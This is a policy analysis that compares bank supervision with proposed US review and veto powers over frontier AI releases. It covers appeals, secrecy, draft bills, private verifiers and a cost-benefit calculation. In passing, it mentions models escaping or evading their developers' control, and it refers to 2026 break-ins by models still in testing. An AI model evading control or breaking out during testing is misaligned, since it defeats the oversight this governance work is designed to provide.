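A reviewer of AI models has more reason than a bank supervisor to keep its tests private, because a developer can adapt to them within days, while a bank needs longer to rearrange its loans. Some test questions about cyberattacks or biological weapons would also be dangerous to publish.

The reviewer could still publish much of the rest, including the dangers it tests for, the result a model must achieve, how many attempts each attacker gets and how it scores them. It could also release old test questions with the scores of older models, similar to the imaginary loan portfolios, so that outside researchers could check whether its scoring made sense without seeing the current questions.

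A developer whose model failed would need more than this to contest the result. The reviewer could show cleared members of the developer's staff the exact tests that the model failed, then stop using those tests. The reviewer would lose some good tests this way, but only after a disputed refusal. It could also pay independent researchers to look for places where its tests are too lenient, since developers have little reason to report them. This would help counter the kind of one-sided comments that Barr expects from banks.

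### How banks appeal, and why they seldom do

The Federal Reserve Board sets a bank's stress capital buffer and also decides any challenge to it. A bank has 15 days to request reconsideration, and the Board has 30 days to reply. Five banks asked in 2020, and the Board rejected all five requests. Two later challenges succeeded. The Board cut Goldman Sachs's buffer from 6.4% to 6.2% in 2024 and Morgan Stanley's from 5.1% to 4.3% in 2025.

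Since 1994, Congress has required each banking agency to let banks appeal examiners' ratings and findings to officials who do not report to whoever made the decision. One such official, the OCC's ombudsman, overruled examiners on a new bank's deposit product. But banks rarely appeal. The same examiners will return, and their ratings affect what a bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it may buy another bank. The law forbids retaliation, but a bank would struggle to prove that a later downgrade was punishment for an appeal.

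Confidentiality rules generally bar a bank from publishing what its examiners told it, so a bank that appeals cannot ask investors or customers to judge the dispute. It also cannot easily find out whether examiners treated a competitor more leniently.

Independence inside an agency can also be short-lived. The FDIC opened a separate appeals office in 2021, abolished it in 2022 after the agency's leadership changed, and proposed to bring it back in 2025 after another change. Courts are only a partial alternative. In 2017 a federal appeals court allowed Builders Bank, a small Illinois bank, to challenge parts of its rating, but not the FDIC's judgment of whether the bank had enough capital.

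Trade groups brought the stress test lawsuit, which avoided some of these difficulties because no individual bank had to sue its own supervisor. Similarly, after the export controls of June 2026, Anthropic negotiated and one of its customers, Legion, sued. Anthropic could dispute the government's reasons in public, which a bank usually cannot do. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary law on court review of agencies, so challengers must rely mainly on arguments that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

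### Pressure to drop lawful customers

A bank can appeal a rating, but it may have nothing to appeal if an examiner hints that it should drop a customer. Critics have long accused US supervisors of using such hints to cut off lawful businesses they dislike, a practice often called debanking.

The charge became prominent with Operation Choke Point, a Justice Department investigation, begun in 2013, of banks that handled payments for fraudulent merchants. The FDIC had published a list of merchant types it associated with higher risk, including payday lenders and gun sellers, and withdrew the list in 2014. In 2015 the FDIC's inspector general reported that the agency had played only a minor part in the operation, and found no evidence that it had used the list to target banks. But some bank executives had concluded that the FDIC wanted them to avoid payday lenders. When the agency settled a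 lawsuit by payday lenders in 2019, it acknowledged that certain employees had acted inconsistently with its policies.

The letters in which the FDIC asked banks to pause crypto services are clearer evidence, because the requests are in writing. But they mostly show supervisors holding back new services rather than ordering banks to close customers' accounts.

Banks also turn customers away for their own reasons. In December 2025 the OCC reported that the nine largest national banks had restricted services to some lawful industries, including oil, firearms and crypto, between 2020 and 2023. Some of these restrictions were published bank policies. But anti-money-laundering laws forbid banks to tell a customer that they have reported a suspicious transaction, so a customer who loses an account may get no explanation and suspect political motives. What examiners tell banks is confidential too,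 so outsiders often cannot tell who made the decision.

In 2025 all three federal banking agencies stopped judging banks on "reputation risk", the danger that bad publicity will harm a bank. Critics had considered it the easiest pretext for pressuring banks because almost any unpopular customer could create such a risk. That August, Trump ordered supervisors to remove reputation risk from their guidance and to look for banks that had denied services for political or religious reasons. The OCC and the FDIC proposed in October to make the change binding, and the Federal Reserve proposed a similar rule in early 2026. Removing a vague standard takes away one way to pressure banks, but the search for past offenders gives supervisors another, because a bank may now keep a risky customer to avoid being accused of bias.

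In 2024, the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the National Rifle Association could pursue its claim that New York's financial regulator had pressed insurers and banks to cut ties with it because of its views. The court held that such pressure, if it occurred, violated the right to free speech. A reviewer of AI models would have similar leverage over developers. It could hint that approval would come sooner if a model answered political questions differently, and there might be no record of the hint.

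### The unpublished framework for frontier models

The White House has told some companies, but not the public, about its framework for testing frontier models. The Federal Reserve refused to do this with its stress test. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the White House previewed the framework in August to a selected group that generally excluded smaller and open-source developers.

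More than 25 organisations from the left and the right have asked the White House to publish the AI framework. In a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, they argue that secrecy strengthens the biggest developers while everyone else works without knowing the rules. Gold (2026) reports in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that two Democratic senators asked officials in October about the industry's influence on the framework.

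Secrecy plausibly favours incumbents, but the advantage is probably small so far because few small companies can build models with the cyber abilities that the executive order covers. The advantage would grow if a smaller developer came close to the threshold. A large competitor could plan its launch around the review, while the smaller developer might not know what to submit or how the government would protect its trade secrets. Developers that publish weights have a particular reason to want to see the text, since early access for a few trusted partners fits poorly with a release that lets anyone copy the model.

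Security can justify classifying the cyber tests, but it is a weaker reason for hiding who must be told about a model, how long officials may keep it or how a developer can complain. Conner's list of unknowns also includes whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. This matters for safety because Britain's AI Security Institute also tested Fable 5 before launch.

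### Protecting developers that officials dislike

Some opponents of a veto fear that officials would use it to punish politically disfavoured companies. Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, argues that they probably would, and that the danger is greater for AI than for drugs because models produce speech. But he considers the present informal system worse than a formal one, which would at least provide public reasons, a chance to appeal and limits set by Congress.

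The events of June 2026 do not show whether politics influenced the government. Officials had a security reason to act against Anthropic, and they slowed OpenAI's release too. They treated Anthropic more harshly, with a legal order instead of a request, but perhaps only because its models were already on sale. Outsiders have no good way to test either explanation without the government's written assessment.

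Published criteria would limit what officials could punish. A law could allow a refusal only for listed dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and bar refusals based on a model's political answers or its developer's choice of customers. A biased official could still exaggerate a listed danger, so the reviewer would also have to give written reasons that cite its evidence. The developer could receive the full reasons and the public a summary without the dangerous details. To prevent informal pressure, the law could make any request to delay or limit a release expire after two days unless the reviewer put it in writing. Under such a law, OpenAI could have asked for written reasons before it agreed to a limited preview.

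An independent board would make it harder for one official to act alone. Its members could serve long, overlapping terms, as Federal Reserve governors do, and publish their votes. Barr's experience shows the limits of this protection, since he lost both stress test votes. But he kept his seat and could publish detailed objections, whereas a single administrator's critics would have had to resign or stay silent. Outsiders can compare his objections with later results.

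A fast appeal to a court would protect developers from the board. Judges could not easily decide whether a model is dangerous, but they could check whether the reviewer had followed its own criteria and had evidence for its main claims. Since the evidence might be classified, the court would need judges and lawyers cleared to read it. A refusal to approve a new model could stay in force during the appeal, while an emergency order against a model already on sale could lapse after 14 days unless the reviewer persuaded a judge to extend it. US federal courts already apply a similar limit to emergency orders they issue without hearing the other side.

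Under that rule, the Commerce Department's order of 12 June would have lapsed on 26 June, only four days before the department lifted its restrictions on Fable 5. But to keep the model offline past 26 June, the department would have had to show a judge the evidence that Anthropic says it received only verbally.

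## Whether the proposed vetoes over model releases could work

By December 2026, members of Congress, campaign groups and AI companies had made at least nine proposals to give the review of frontier models a stronger legal basis. Several would let officials stop a model in an emergency, but few would make a developer wait for permission before an ordinary release.

### Stopping a model in an emergency

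The July version of the *FRONTIER Act* would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", but it would not require sign-off before release. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have contributed in one of the ways the bill lists, such as by helping someone build a weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

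The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which would last at most 45 days. Before issuing it, the Secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer could request a hearing within 10 days of the order, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold the hearing and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to disclose the information behind the order and show that the evidence supported it. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on new findings.

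A court could not review the order until it became final, unless the developer argued that the law itself was unconstitutional. A model could therefore be offline for 45 days before a judge considered the evidence. The export controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so under this bill they could have ended before a decision was made at the hearing stage. But Anthropic would have received the basis for the order in writing.

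The bill would also make this procedure the only lawful way for federal officials to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if officials used an export licence instead. They might avoid that limit by citing another ground, such as a danger that was serious but not imminent.

Anthropic has offered lawmakers a draft bill with similar thresholds. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), officials could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), Hashim argued that the draft was much weaker than the *FRONTIER Act* and might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now.

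Under both texts, if a developer had barely tested a model, officials would have no proof of imminent danger and so no grounds for an emergency order. The Federal Reserve, by contrast, could object to a capital plan solely because its analysis was poor.

Senators discussed putting more of the burden on developers by letting the commerce secretary ask for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft bill would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

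### Examiners inside the companies

The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants the government to write the standards and check whether developers meet them. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* covers developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have begun or completed a training run of at least 10^26 operations. These developers would publish safety plans that meet federal minimums for five dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The regulator would update the minimums on a fixed schedule and could not reduce the required margin of safety.

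ARI wants one government team to test the models and another to inspect the developer's practices, because each can catch what the other misses. The testers can find that a model crossed a danger threshold and the developer did nothing, while the inspectors can find that the developer never ran its own tests. The inspection team would be modelled on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks.

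In ARI's hypothetical example, a developer notifies its resident examiners 45 days before it plans to use a new model internally. The examiners have known about the model for months. Specialists from a national laboratory then come to test it. Each group of specialists tests for the same danger at every developer, much as the Federal Reserve's specialist teams compared banks.

An emergency order under ARI's blueprint would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, a much shorter limit than the one in the *FRONTIER Act*. But the blueprint also contains a broader veto. If the developer and the government disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, development or deployment would halt until they resolved the dispute. The blueprint sets no deadline for this, so a developer could wait indefinitely, as banks did in the cryptocurrency reviews.

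The unsigned *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) also proposes embedded federal examiners, citing the oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. The examiners would have full access to models and facilities but would deal only with national security. Federal agencies would have six months to publish a scale of AI hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. The framework does not say that examiners could refuse a release. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners also had access and found many faults, but they did not force the bank to fix them in time.

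The SAFE AI Act would give government evaluators a clearer veto. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft followed within about two weeks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that evaluators embedded in the companies would test each model before internal or external use. Models would have to meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

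That bill addresses models that cause harm before release. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities and require a set level of human oversight. The Secretary's emergency power would begin almost immediately, but most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months. At 20 major releases a year, about 30 models would come out before the ordinary reviews began.

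### Private verifiers and an industry-funded regulator

Other proposals rely on private organisations for most of the checking. Under the *FRONTIER Act*, a licensed verifier would judge whether a very large developer had taken enough precautions for its models' expected benefits to outweigh their catastrophic risk. Each verifier would propose its own tests and measures when applying for a licence. Two verifiers could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model, and the developer would choose which one to hire.

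The bill gives verifiers a reason to be strict. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate protection, unless it had identified the fault and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer did not make. But the bill also shields verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. ARI opposes shielding them this way wherever the public depends on their work.

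ARI would use private verifiers only to assist government examiners, and only once enough verifiers existed. Developers would pay fees into a fund run by the regulator. The regulator would pay verifiers from the fund and limit how much of a verifier's revenue could come from one developer. That limit is hard to set because verifiers would have few customers. A verifier that worked only for five frontier developers would get 20% or more of its revenue from at least one of them.

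Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system, in which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. It would also rely on outside verifiers, and a shortage of them would do more damage than under the FRONTIER Act, which would still let releases go ahead.

Such a shortage is likely at first. ARI sees no healthy market for verifiers today, but the Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, as Hashim and his co-authors also report. Developers will therefore need auditors before Congress has set any licensing rules.

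OpenAI published its own federal plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), in June. Khan (2026), in a critique with the same title, objected that the plan depended on evaluation methods and certified assessors that did not yet exist. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment. An evaluation would give officials evidence, but they would need a separate power to refuse a release. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) would require government testing of the most advanced models before release.

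Google and some officials prefer an industry-funded regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body that writes and enforces rules for US brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Lawfare traces the AI version to an April article, followed by Google's plan in June. According to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body of this kind on 14 July. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar proposal, which the White House was reviewing.

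A broker needs FINRA's approval for a material change in its business, and FINRA can suspend or expel a broker that breaks the rules. An AI regulator funded by industry fees, like FINRA, could offer higher salaries than most government agencies. But FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it could keep operating without any one firm's fees. A body funded equally by five AI developers would get a fifth of its budget from each company it might have to refuse.

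### Seven tests for a workable veto

The table compares four of the proposals on features that mattered in banking. The FINRA column describes the rules for brokers, which an AI version might not copy.

| Test | *FRONTIER Act*, July version | ARI blueprint | FINRA model | November framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable standard | Weak; each verifier proposes its own tests | Federal minimums, not yet written | Written rules that the SEC reviews | Hazard levels, due within six months |
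| Rule on which changes need review | Vague until officials write criteria | Not defined | Approval for material business changes | None |
| Enough skilled staff | Depends on a new market of verifiers | Government hires first; verifiers may help later | Industry fees pay for staff | Federal examiners; number not given |
| Deadlines | For reports, hearings and orders | 72 hours for emergency orders; none for other disputes | Set periods for applications | None for reviews |
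| Independence | Developer picks the verifier | Shared fee fund, staff rotation and limits on job moves | Industry pays and holds some board seats | Federal examiners |
| Appeal | Hearing, then a court once the order is final | Court review of emergency orders | SEC, then a court | None described |
| Power after release | Only against imminent catastrophe | Recall or compulsory fixes | Fines, suspension or expulsion | No power to recall |

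None of the three AI proposals passes every test. ARI's would be the easiest to fix, because Congress could add a deadline and a definition of material changes in a few lines. The *FRONTIER Act* has the most detailed deadlines and appeal process, but no law can quickly create a group of experienced verifiers.

Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the *FRONTIER Act*. Hashim and colleagues report that the new version still lacks binding federal safety standards but no longer overrides stronger state laws. The July version would have replaced state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, including those in California, New York and Illinois, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office. Under the new version, states could still act if federal reviewers were slow or lenient.

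### Why drug approval is an imperfect model

Carpenter and Ezell considered approval before release in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which a firm must carry out a minimum amount of experimentation and obtain a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. They doubt that a simple version of this system would suit frontier AI.

Part of the difficulty is defining the product. A drug company sells the compound it tested, but an AI developer can keep changing a model and its tools after release. Several companies may also share control of a model in use, so the one that applied for approval may not be the one that creates the danger. EU rules on changes to banks' risk models suggest ways to handle changes after release, and approval conditions could assign responsibility when companies share control.

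Carpenter and Ezell also point to deep uncertainty about the harms and to risks that spread beyond the user. Unlike a drug trial, which can measure how often patients suffer a side effect, a few weeks of model testing cannot measure how often the model will contribute to a disaster that has never happened. Approval works best when the required experiments can predict the harm officials want to prevent, so it is better suited to testing for known cyberattack methods than for a model's possible behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

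They expect that better testing and experience with other kinds of regulation could make approval more workable. This favours starting with compulsory testing and incident reports. But officials would need an emergency power in the meantime, or they could find a serious danger and have no clear means of stopping it.

### Reviewers who know less than developers

Brundage et al. (2026) warn that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. A reviewer who can't judge those claims might block safe models and approve dangerous ones.

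The usual proposal is to give assessors better access. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving independent assessors access similar to that of employees, keeping assessments continuous, and publishing detailed reports at least quarterly. The assessments would start with how developers monitor their internal agents, what those agents may do, and whether the models are aligned. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* likewise argues that periodic inspections and standard reports are inadequate for such a fast-moving industry.

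Access would reduce the gap in knowledge between the supervisor and the developer without closing it, because the developer would still choose its research directions and understand its own code better. But a supervisor can find an unmonitored system or an unsupported claim without being able to build a frontier model, just as a bank examiner can find a missing control without being a successful trader.

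The case for access also casts doubt on making release the main point of control. Leicht argues in *Send Them In* that the government may need to intervene long before deployment, because some of the worst risks come from decisions about how to set up training. The 2026 break-ins by models still in testing support his argument. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal use, so it comes closer to meeting his objection than a bill that covers only release.

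### Incumbents and political abuse

Critics of the White House's unpublished framework fear that review favours the largest developers. The proposals limit this by exempting small firms, but a developer just above the threshold could still face a heavy burden. If five developers split the middle staffing estimate's yearly cost of $44 million equally, each would pay about $9 million. That is roughly 0.5% of yearly revenue for a company at the *FRONTIER Act*'s threshold of $5 billion in revenue over three years. For a developer at ARI's threshold of $100 million a year in training spending, it is about 9% of the training budget. Basing fees on revenue would solve much of this problem, but developers would still have to pay to prepare their submissions.

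A veto could also let officials punish companies they dislike, as Londoño argued for the Cato Institute. The *FRONTIER Act* would make that harder by requiring officials to put their findings in writing, publish final orders with any necessary redactions, and send Congress every emergency order within three days. But the Secretary, a political appointee, would make the decision and would not need the department's AI security chief to agree. ARI's 72-hour limit offers more protection because officials would soon have to defend the order in court.

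In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, argued that companies could not be trusted to set their own safety rules. Their argument counters the case for self-regulation, but the government still needs to be constrained too.

### Foreign and open-weight rivals

A domestic veto may achieve little if another country releases a similar model. In a Hoover Institution working paper, Koonin argues that AI restrictions are harder to verify than earlier controls on technology with both civilian and military uses. He expects that countries will comply only where it suits them and that the benefits of AI will weaken public support for lasting restraint. He would put more effort into shaping AI development and making society resilient to misuse.

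A domestic review would not cover model weights published by foreign developers. Delaying the strongest domestic model could still give companies a few months to repair software that the model can attack. That benefit depends on how far behind the rival foreign model is and whether companies use the time.

Other countries may adopt similar controls. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a UK parliamentary report, listed gaps in AI regulation under headings including evidence of safety before release, a power to stop, and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. If several large markets required such evidence, a developer would gain less by releasing first in a country that did not.

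### When a delay is worth its cost

Supporters of AI regulation also worry about slowing the industry. Obernolte said Congress had to keep pace "without undermining American innovation", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A simple calculation shows when the protection would justify a delay. Reviewing every release is worthwhile if:

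chance of danger × chance of catching it × harm avoided > chance of safety × cost of delay

Suppose 1% of major releases are dangerous. At 20 releases a year, that means one every five years on average. The review catches half of them, preventing $100 billion of harm each time. It also delays every safe release by 30 days, which costs the developer and its customers $10 million a day. These figures are illustrative.

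The expected gain per release is 1% × 50% × $100 billion, or $500 million. The expected cost is 99% × $300 million, or $297 million. The review's expected net gain is $203 million per release. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input, with starting value | Lower value | Net gain or loss | Higher value | Net gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided: $100 billion | $1 billion | −$292 million | $1 trillion | +$4.7 billion |
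| Chance that a release is dangerous: 1% | 0.1% | −$250 million | 5% | +$2.2 billion |
| Chance that the review catches it: 50% | 20% | −$97 million | 80% | +$503 million |
| Length of delay: 30 days | 7 days | +$431 million | 90 days | −$391 million |
| Cost of each day: $10 million | $3 million | +$411 million | $30 million | −$391 million |

The expected gain from a veto depends most on the harm avoided, followed by the chance that a release is dangerous. Doubling the harm has the same effect as doubling either that chance or the chance that a review catches a dangerous model. But estimates of the harm could reasonably differ by a factor of a thousand, whereas a review that already catches half of all dangerous models can at most double its success rate. People who disagree about whether AI could cause a trillion-dollar disaster will therefore disagree about a veto even if they accept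 every other figure.

The *FRONTIER Act*'s $1 billion threshold would be too low to justify delaying every release. If $1 billion of harm were at stake and the other figures stayed the same, a 30-day wait would be worthwhile only if the chance of danger reached about 38%. The threshold makes more sense for an emergency order, which delays only a model that officials already have reason to fear.

If there is a 60% chance that a foreign rival will soon cause the same harm anyway, the expected harm avoided falls to $40 billion. The gain then drops to $200 million, and the review makes a net loss of $97 million per release. But developers might make their models safer because they expect a review. If this cut the share of dangerous submissions from 1% to 0.8%, the gain in the original example would rise from $500 million to $600 million.

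The calculation treats a 1% chance of losing $100 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $1 billion. A government that would pay extra to avoid a catastrophe, as people do when they buy insurance, should accept a review even when the estimated harm is somewhat lower.

Officials cannot determine how dangerous future models will be, but they can control how long a review delays a release. With a 90-day delay, the harm avoided would have to exceed $178 billion for the review to break even. That threshold falls to $59 billion at 30 days and $14 billion at seven days. If examiners finished their tests while the developer was still completing its own, the review would add no delay. The main remaining cost would be the reviewer's staff, about $2.2 million per release under the middle estimate, and the review would break even at $440 million of harm.
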